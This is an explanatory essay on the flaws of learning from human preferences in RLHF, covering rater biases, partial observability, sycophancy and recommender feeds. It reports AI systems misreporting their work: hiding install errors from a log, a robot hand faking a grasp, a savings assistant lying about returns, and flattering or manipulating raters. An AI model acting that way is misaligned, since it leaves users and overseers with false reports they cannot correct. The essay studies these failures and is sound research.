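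A more flexible reward model can't solve the problem either. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults explains the observed choices perfectly. For example, C could still be the best solution if raters had strong enough defaults against it. If we assume that there are no defaults, the direction of each majority shows which option is better, but A could be worth 2 or 200, depending on how little attention it got. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, with attention and defaults in place of the planner. The learner needs further assumptions or another kind of measurement to separate attention and defaults from reward.

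### Looking for cycles in chatbot votes

If raters' answers come from a single set of scores, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero. In the maths example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so the preferences contain a cycle even though no majority contradicts another.

Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. He then calculated the cyclic share, the fraction of the variation in the log-odds (measured by their squares) that no set of scores can reproduce. It was 4.2% in these votes, compared with 31% in the maths example.

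Some of that comes from chance, since a limited number of votes never matches the underlying probabilities exactly. To find out how much, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of the sets. A share as high as 4.2% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The effect is statistically significant in this test but small. Using one score per model loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit, and perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for chance. When Xing counted a tie as half a win for each model, the effect was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

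The cycles may come from combining votes from many people on many kinds of question, rather than from inattention. If programmers, poets and students each rank three models consistently but differently, their combined votes can form a cycle even if everyone pays full attention. Xing acknowledges this, and also notes that the website chose which pairs people saw.

The test can miss biases too. Suppose raters add a fixed bonus to every long answer. The bonuses cancel around any loop of comparisons, so they create no cycle, and the reward model learns to reward length. Xing points out that a bias of this kind fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and can still reverse the order of two answers.

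### What response times reveal

Time might help separate attention from reward. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference for each choice.

People took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, which is still very little but far more than the choice itself carried.

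People also varied widely in how much the same difference affected their choices. The slope relating the size of the difference to the log-odds of a correct choice, which corresponds to β, was six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same as the rise from one step of real difference. Xing notes that people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

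Response times may not expose the dangerous dose. The tilt of a bar is visible, so a slow answer suggests that the person is struggling with a small difference. But a rater who never thinks to check the dose may respond as quickly as one who has found a clear winner. A slow response could mean that the two answers are close or that the rater is working hard to find a hidden flaw. Xing also cautions that the bar experiment tested perception, not preferences, and did not involve raters of language models.

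The more direct remedy is to help raters notice what matters, because asking more people to make the same inattentive comparison adds little. Xing defines the correct answer as the one a rater would give after considering all the relevant information by the developer's intended standard. This definition works well for a medical dose, which everyone would want the rater to check. But it assumes that careful thought leads to a stable answer, and it leaves the developer to decide what raters should consider.

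### Giving biased comparisons less weight

Instead of improving the raters, a learner could try to recognise their biased answers and trust them less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by giving every comparison its own β. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then:

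β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k·(θ − D))]

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A comparison with D = 0.2 therefore gets a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets a β of 0.002. At the start of training, when the reward model scores both answers equally, the first comparison influences it about 400 times as strongly as the second.

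The judge assesses the answer that the rater chose, because some people avoid the bias that a question tends to cause. In a well-known puzzle, people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A correct answer is therefore particularly useful, and a learner that discounted all answers to the question would lose that information. In a small test on a set of 205 questions, the trained model was correct 9.4% of the time when β was based only on the question, about the same as with a fixed β. Basing β on the chosen answer raised this to 54.6%.

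For the main experiment, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. They paired a correct answer with a biased one in each case. No human raters took part. A program marked the biased answer as preferred in three comparisons for every one in which it marked the correct answer. They then fitted a reward model to these labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often the trained model chose the correct answer on new cases. They also tried other proportions of biased labels:

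| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model was correct 42.4% of the time. With three biased labels for each correct one, the other fixed values of β tested (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) also left it correct only about 1.7% of the time. This follows from the Boltzmann formula, in which a fixed β changes only the scale of the rewards, so if three quarters of the labels favour the biased answer, the reward model will too. The model trained with the adjusted β did about as well as before on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

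These results show that the method works when the judge can identify the biased answer. In this experiment, that is nearly the same as identifying the wrong answer, because every pair contained one biased answer and one correct one. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a model trained directly on the judge's verdicts. The experiment therefore can't show how much the simulated raters added to the information in those verdicts.

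The judge was a small language model that, for some biases, systematically picked the wrong answer as the biased one. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify those biases and reversed the judge's scores for them. The judge then identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. Compared with a fixed β, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate.

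Real raters would make the judge's task harder. They may share the judge's biases, or make mistakes that psychologists haven't named. The method also needs some raters to get each kind of question right. Because β is never negative, the method can give a biased answer almost no weight, but it can't treat that answer as evidence for the other one. If every rater chose the feminist bank teller, lowering β would only make the reward model learn the mistake more slowly.

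Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that a bias can hide, and they acknowledge that letting a language model decide when this has happened risks paternalism. In their data, the correct answer is the one that the test designers marked as correct or least biased. This is easy to defend for the Linda problem, because the answer follows from the laws of probability. It is harder to defend for the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because of what one has already spent on it. Someone who finishes a dull novel after reading 300 pages may be making that mistake, or may want to know how it ends. If the judge wrongly labels the choice a mistake, the learner will ignore a real preference.

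## When raters cannot see or know enough

In one of its early experiments with human comparisons, OpenAI tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth.

Even attentive, unbiased raters can make this mistake. The raters here wanted a grasp and chose the clips that seemed to show one, but on camera a hand in front of the object could look like a grasp. The reward model therefore learned that putting the hand in front of the object was good. More raters watching through the same camera would probably have made the same mistake.

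### A log with the errors left out

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who see only part of what a machine did. This is common. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to search the web doesn't see the pages it read, but can still press the thumbs-up button.

Lang and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but change the values that it compares. The rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what might have produced it. The value of the observation to the rater is then an average:

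value of o = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

Here s is a possible course of events, G(s) is its total reward, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing the log o. Standard RLHF treats a judgement of the log as a judgement of the events behind it, so the policy learns to produce logs that look good to the rater.

In their example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a program that needs the drivers. Success adds 10 and a visible failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which the user minds slightly more, so a hidden failure subtracts 6. The totals are 11 for success, 1 for stopping after the drivers, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one.

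If a log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. A visible failure gets −4, so hiding it improves the rating. For two cases, the table shows each policy's average reward and how good the policy looks to the rater. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure after seeing the short log.

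| Policy | Actual reward (50% chance of success) | How it looks (50% suspicion) | Actual reward (10% chance of success) | How it looks (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant should try CUDA and log any errors. RLHF instead selects a policy that hides them, because the rater values that policy at 4.5 when it is really worth 3. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy does this if it looks better to the rater than the best policy does and, on average, makes the rater overestimate its results by more than the best policy does. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

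In the second case, CUDA will probably fail, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But the suspicious rater sees the short log and thinks the assistant is probably hiding something. RLHF therefore favors trying to install CUDA with full logging, which loses 2.5 on average but shows that the assistant hid nothing. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up real reward to keep the rater from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and has no time left to plan the next steps.

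They prove that if each course of events always produces the same observation, and RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best over one that is, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Making raters more suspicious helps in the first case, where RLHF produces the right policy if their suspicion is above 5/6 (about 83%). But if the chance of success is below one in three, stopping is best, and no level of suspicion makes RLHF produce a policy that stops unless success is impossible. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would make no error on average, but raters rarely know this because they are usually there to find it out.

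### Crediting the rater with what they thought they saw

When a diner walked to a closed noodle shop, Evans and colleagues avoided misreading the choice by modelling what the diner believed. Lang and colleagues apply the same idea to human comparisons. If the learner has an accurate model of what a rater believes after seeing each log, it can search for rewards that, together with those beliefs, explain the rater's answers.

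Sometimes this recovers everything the learner needs. In a second example, the assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on. This time the log is silent when NumPy succeeds and shows an error when it fails. Suppose the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means success, and the comparisons show that they value it at 5.5. Other logs, which leave no doubt about what happened, show that a failed attempt at NumPy costs 1 and that Python followed by a failure is worth 0. Python alone must then be worth 1. If x is the value of having both programs:

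0.9 · x + 0.1 · 1 = 5.5

So x is 6. A learner that ignored the rater's beliefs would assign 5.5 to every silent log. The assistant would then install Python and stop, which carries no risk of a visible failure.

In the CUDA example, this calculation can't recover the separate values of a successful installation with and without suppressed errors, because both produce the same log. The comparisons reveal only an average of the two values. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the answers exactly as well as −90 without suppression and 110 with it. A learner that settled on the second pair would train the assistant to suppress errors every time. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of all changes to the reward function that cancel out, under the rater's beliefs, for every possible observation. Even unlimited comparisons don't reduce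 it.

Lang and colleagues tested standard RLHF and a learner that knew the rater's beliefs in four simulated cases. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The other learner found it in three, though they attribute one success to luck, and in the fourth it still hid errors. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. But their learner is given the beliefs in advance, whereas Evans and colleagues' learner had to infer beliefs and wants together.

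Nobody could write down what a rater believes about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs by *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If the rater thought it did, the learner credits their approval to grasping the ball and not to standing in front of it. The same approach covers raters who see everything but can't assess it, like someone reading a mathematical proof they lack the skill to check. As a real example, Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people who had limited time or competence into thinking the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

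The learner can recover the value of each feature only if the rater's beliefs vary enough to separate them. If a rater who thinks a proof is correct always thinks it is elegant as well, their approval doesn't show which they care about. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can use a broader belief model than the rater's true one, provided it can represent all the values and ratings that the true one allows and adds no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from large AI systems that have already learned many human concepts, but their work is theoretical and the suggestion is untested.

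### Essay tips, deadlines and campus tours

The learner can also lack facts about the raters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. This may be who the rater is, what they know, or which instructions they followed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the rest, average utility rises by 3.2, but four out of five comparisons go against mentioning it. They assume that each person always picks the option they prefer, so a comparison doesn't show how strong the preference is.

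With three or more options, the result can also differ from what most people want. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals.

Suppose the chatbot can open with essay tips, a list of deadlines or a campus tour. Sixty per cent of the students have to write an essay and the others don't:

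| Opening | Value to the 60% with an essay | Value to the 40% without | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Deadlines | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Campus tour | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Essay tips have the highest average value and beat each of the other two options by 60% to 40%. Deadlines lose to essay tips, but everyone prefers them to the tour. Their Borda count is therefore (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%, compared with 60% for essay tips, so the reward model ranks deadlines first. If the tour weren't an option, essay tips would come first.

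This gives raters a reason to lie. If the students with essays all claimed to prefer the tour to the deadlines, the deadlines would fall to 40%, the tour would rise to 50%, and essay tips would win.

Fitting the same answers differently can't reliably find the option with the highest average value. If essay tips were worth only 1.1 to the first group, every student would answer as before, but the average value of essay tips would drop to 0.66 and deadlines would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons with hidden context. The order inferred from comparisons does match the order of the averages under some conditions, such as when people's values for each option vary around its average independently and with the same distribution.

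The learner can at least detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on a public data set in which some raters had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others how harmless, with no label to show which. The standard reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring answers this way makes the system cautious where raters disagree, which doesn't always serve the minority. In the Pell Grant example, it could count against mentioning the grant.

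### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users often know too little to judge a chatbot's advice, because they rate it before acting on it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was markedly *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

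OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and says that changes to the model's memory may also have contributed, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings did alone.

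The same weakness affected the tests before release. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

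A mild preference for agreement among raters can become a strong tendency in the trained model. If raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 62% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model gives agreement an extra reward of about 0.5. If training then uses Stiennon and colleagues' penalty for drifting from the original model, with weight c, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/c) and rescales. With c = 0.25, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. If 40% of the original model's answers agreed with the user, 83% of the trained model's answers will, all else being equal.

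*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process in general. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises its main result: the change in agreement depends on how agreement correlates with the learned reward among the original model's answers. To a first approximation, agreement increases if agreeing answers get a higher reward on average. As a remedy, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* changes the training so that agreement can't increase, while keeping the policy as close as possible to what it would otherwise have become. This doesn't remove any excessive agreement that the original model already had.

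The best measurements of how common sycophancy is and how people respond to it come from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum voters had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. Reddit votes are an imperfect standard, and newer models may behave differently.

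In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic one were about one point more convinced that they were right, on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. A user may rate such an answer highly because they don't realise what it left out or because they want comfort more than good advice, and we can't tell which from the rating.

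### Rating the advice after the purchase

One remedy is to collect ratings only after the rater knows the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the example of a shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the available models had it, when none did, and the shopper was pleased with this answer until the television arrived.

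Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. After the shopper decides, a language model predicts the outcome, and the shopper rates the chatbot only after seeing this prediction. The simulation must not depend on what the chatbot said, or the chatbot could raise its rating by saying things that improve the predicted outcome. Errors in an independent simulation don't give the chatbot any reason to mislead.

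Researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given in hindsight, with a language model in place of human raters. Then 200 people each used one of the chatbots in a simulated shop. They rated it once after deciding what, if anything, to buy, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The study scored the actual benefit to each person as −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

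| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have no reason to replace that chatbot.

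A buyer can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution once it arrives. Advice about a quarrel or a career is much harder to assess in hindsight, because the results may take years and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated, long-term effects. The evidence that the benefits of hindsight training extend to sycophancy was also slight. On a separate test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.667.

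### Showing raters more

Another remedy is to help raters evaluate what they are shown. Adding the white lines to the robot's scene was a simple way to do this, but the researchers already knew that depth was the problem.

Lang and colleagues discuss two more general options without testing either on people. One is to combine many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on everything that happened. In the first CUDA case, raters who see only the log give a hidden failure a value of −2, while raters who see everything give it −5. If raters reported these values as scores and the learner averaged them, two thirds of the ratings would have to come from raters who saw everything before hiding a failure looked no better than admitting it, which has a value of −4. A learner that recorded which raters had seen everything could give their ratings priority and would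 need far fewer of them.

The other option is to let raters question the system about what it did. A rater could ask whether the assistant had suppressed any errors, and an honest answer would remove the doubt about the short log. But Lang and colleagues point out that getting a system to report reliably what it knows is an unsolved problem. If raters can't check the answers, the system may learn to give answers they like. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them that their investments are growing. Their theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that what the rater observes depends on what happened and not directly on what the system says.

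## Which preferences a learner should aim for

Even raters who had full information and made no mistakes could have conflicting preferences. For example, a smoker wants a cigarette tonight but will wish tomorrow that he hadn't had it. A learner can treat one of these preferences as a mistake only if someone has decided which one counts.

Evans and colleagues measure preference by undiscounted reward, so they count any extra weight on the present as an error, even for someone who has thought it over and would rather enjoy being 40 than being 80. Christiano and colleagues' method treats whatever the rater picks when asked as the preference, apart from random errors. Both are reasonable ways to get a program running, but if a smoker in the middle of a craving says he would rather smoke, the first approach counts his answer as an error and the second counts it as his preference.

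### Four ways to order dinner

Suppose Tomas, who has high cholesterol, lets an assistant order his dinner. When he orders for himself, he gets fried chicken most nights. If the assistant asks, he says he wants the salad for the sake of his heart. He doesn't know that the restaurant now makes pork dumplings, but if he did, he would always order them instead of the chicken. If he thought it over and talked to his doctor, he would settle on salad during the week and dumplings on Fridays.

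| Target | What the assistant orders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His choices now | Chicken | Counts habit and temptation as wants |
| His stated preferences | Salad | Includes his false beliefs, and answers he gives because they sound good |
| His choices if informed | Dumplings | Leaves temptation in place |
| His judgement after deliberation | Salad, with dumplings on Fridays | Depends on what he reads, whom he talks to and when he stops |

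Telling Tomas about the dumplings doesn't strengthen his willpower, so temptation still affects his informed choice. Under Evans and colleagues' definition, the assistant would use the true facts and add up each dish's pleasure and later harm without discounting. That might mean salad every night, unless the reward function also includes the value to him of Fridays with his brother.

### When longer sessions mean happier users

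Social media platforms mostly aim for the first of these targets, and they have far more data on it than anyone has on the others. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because the guest likes chips, or move it because the guest would rather stop, but can't tell from the eating alone which the guest would want.

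In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item in a feed, the thoughtful self is still interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, and then the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. An item is worth v on average while the thoughtful self is interested, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. For a user who visits the platform:

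average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the thoughtful self wanted, and the second covers the overrun. If the net value would be negative, the thoughtful self foresees this and the user stays away. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
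|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that records only session length can't tell the second feed from the third. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions lengthen until, at ten items, the user gains nothing from visiting. Past that point, the user abruptly leaves the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so this happens because it misreads them rather than because it is greedy.

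They also stipulate that the thoughtful self's preferences are the "actual" ones, much as Evans and colleagues do with undiscounted reward. Someone who thinks silly videos are a fine way to spend an evening would object to counting the overrun as a loss. Their model does allow for content that appeals to both selves, and they warn against assuming that everything impulsive is bad.

### Asking users about their feeds

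Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured how far choices and stated preferences diverge on a real platform. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set held the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown the user. The algorithm selected these by predicting engagement, such as replies and retweets. The other set held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

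Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so the experiment can't show what a whole platform ranked this way would look like. But it suggests that people may want one-sided politics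 on reflection as well as on impulse, so switching a learner from clicks to surveys won't necessarily remove that bias.

A person's choices can also conflict with one another. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds, such as caring or tradition. For each user, they compared the ranking of values in the posts with the user's own ranking. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that users followed, but −0.15 for what the algorithm promoted.

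Replies may explain part of the gap. The posts that people liked and reposted expressed values similar to their own, but the posts they replied to mostly didn't, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and in a replication the pattern differed by party, with a correlation of about −0.20 for Democrats and a slightly positive one for Republicans. Following, liking and replying are all choices, so a learner that aims for "what people choose" has to decide what each kind of choice is evidence of.

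### Predicting a slower judgement

Careful judgements take a long time to collect. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and other researchers proposed gathering many fast judgements and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow ones. If judging a piece of advice carefully takes an hour and judging it quickly takes 30 seconds, one careful judgement takes as long as 120 quick ones. Suppose people judge 50 pieces of advice quickly and then carefully, and usually change their minds about the ones that flattered them. A model could use this pattern to correct thousands of other quick judgements.

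Horter and colleagues need a language model to decide which answers are biased. This approach would instead use people's own later verdicts to show which way their first ones had erred. But the researchers who tested it reported serious limitations in the data they collected. They also used factual questions, such as whether a political statement was true, where someone can check whether thinking longer brings people closer to the truth. There is no such check if Tomas changes his mind about Fridays after thinking for a second weekend.

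### Doing a task well and living well

For many purposes, a machine doesn't need to settle any of this. Christiano distinguishes *narrow* value learning, or learning what someone wants done in a particular task, from *ambitious* value learning, or learning a full account of their values. A robot that tidies someone's kitchen needs to learn where the cups go, but it doesn't need to learn what a good life would be for that person.

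Comparisons suit the narrow version. A rater comparing two backflips judges which is the better backflip, and the answer doesn't show whether more backflips would improve the rater's life. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. They think a single reward function is often adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because in those tasks people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They don't expect such a reward function to work in other situations.

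Evans and colleagues' approach has a more ambitious aim, because it infers standing preferences that should still hold on a new map. But extending it from restaurants to a person's whole life would require defending undiscounted reward as the measure of what someone wants, and modelling more biases.

The narrow version also has limits. Even in a small task like ordering dinner, the right choice depends on how Tomas weighs pleasure against health. The problem is more serious for a chatbot that gives advice about a quarrel.

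Combining many narrow reward functions can also go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that has a separate reward function for each context and adds up the rewards over time. Suppose it usually earns 0.9 for a film recommendation and 0.4 for help with a tax return. It can then earn more by steering the user towards films, even though each reward function is accurate. One remedy they discuss is to make the assistant's preferences incomplete, so that it does its best within each context but has no preference between contexts. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

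### A robot that stays unsure

Another response is to build a machine that is uncertain about what the person wants. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these as the person acts. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under these probabilities. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the robot watches first and acts later, it can act cautiously or ask questions while it is still learning, and the person can act purely to teach it.

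Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that Tomas wants salad tonight and otherwise expects him to want dumplings. The right dish is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, so ordering salad without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking annoys him, at a cost of 1:

| How often Tomas's answer is right | Value of asking first | Value of ordering salad | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 2 | Ask |
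| 80% | 5 | 2 | Ask |
| 60% | 1 | 2 | Order salad |

The assistant asks because it is unsure, so it needs no separate rule telling it to. But the last row shows that it also needs a choice model. If it underrates Tomas's judgement, it stops consulting him, even when it knows little about what he wants. If it instead treats his evening cravings as reliable reports, it will grow steadily more certain that he wants chicken, until it is no longer unsure enough to ask him.

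The proposal also assumes that a reward function exists and that the person knows it. Tomas doesn't yet know what he would conclude after his weekend of thinking. The robot can wait for him to find out, but someone still has to tell it whether to act on the answer Tomas gives tonight or the one he would give on Sunday.

### Correcting people for their own good

If Tomas asks for chicken and the assistant sends salad, he can fairly complain of paternalism. He can object that neither the designer nor the machine has the standing to decide that he doesn't want what he asked for.

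Horter and colleagues acknowledge that their method carries this risk, but say they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a language model shouldn't learn the shortcuts people use to save mental effort, because its users may accept the resulting biased answers without much questioning.

This defence works better for errors of reasoning, such as the one about Linda, than for choices about how to live. Experiments can show that people in general give too much weight to the present, but they can't show that Tomas did so on a particular Friday. The designer also has to decide beforehand how much weight is too much.

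Refusing to correct people's choices is also a decision about which preferences to serve. A host who keeps refilling the chip bowl serves the guests' impulses, and a platform that ranks content by engagement does the same for millions of people.

Part of the disagreement goes away if we separate what a machine infers from what it may do about it. The assistant could conclude that Tomas would be happier with the salad, mention it once, and still order the chicken. Tomas could also impose his own constraint by telling it in advance to ignore requests for chicken on weeknights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think that in hard choices a good assistant should help the person choose with better information and remain neutral about which option is best. This separation works less well when the machine has to act without asking, as when a feed must put something first or a reward model must score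 every answer.

### When the machine changes what people want

Suppose Tomas sets his rule about weeknights in January and asks the assistant to drop it in March. He may have relapsed, or he may have changed his mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies cases like this, including ones where the assistant caused the change.

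In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. To Bob as he is now, each such showing is worth −100. To the Bob he would become, each is worth +100. Doing nothing is worth 0 to him now. Over ten days, the result depends on whose judgement the designers use:

| Whose judgement counts | Total if the system shows conspiracies every day | What the system learns to do |
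|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −1,000 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Convert him |
| Bob at the end | +1,000 | Convert him |

Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that maximise engagement over time to the second row. They place RLHF, including the 2017 method, in the third, because raters judge behaviour after they have seen it. The timing matters little for a clip of a hopping robot, which is unlikely to change anyone's values, but a chatbot can use flattery or an air of authority to win over raters before they judge it.

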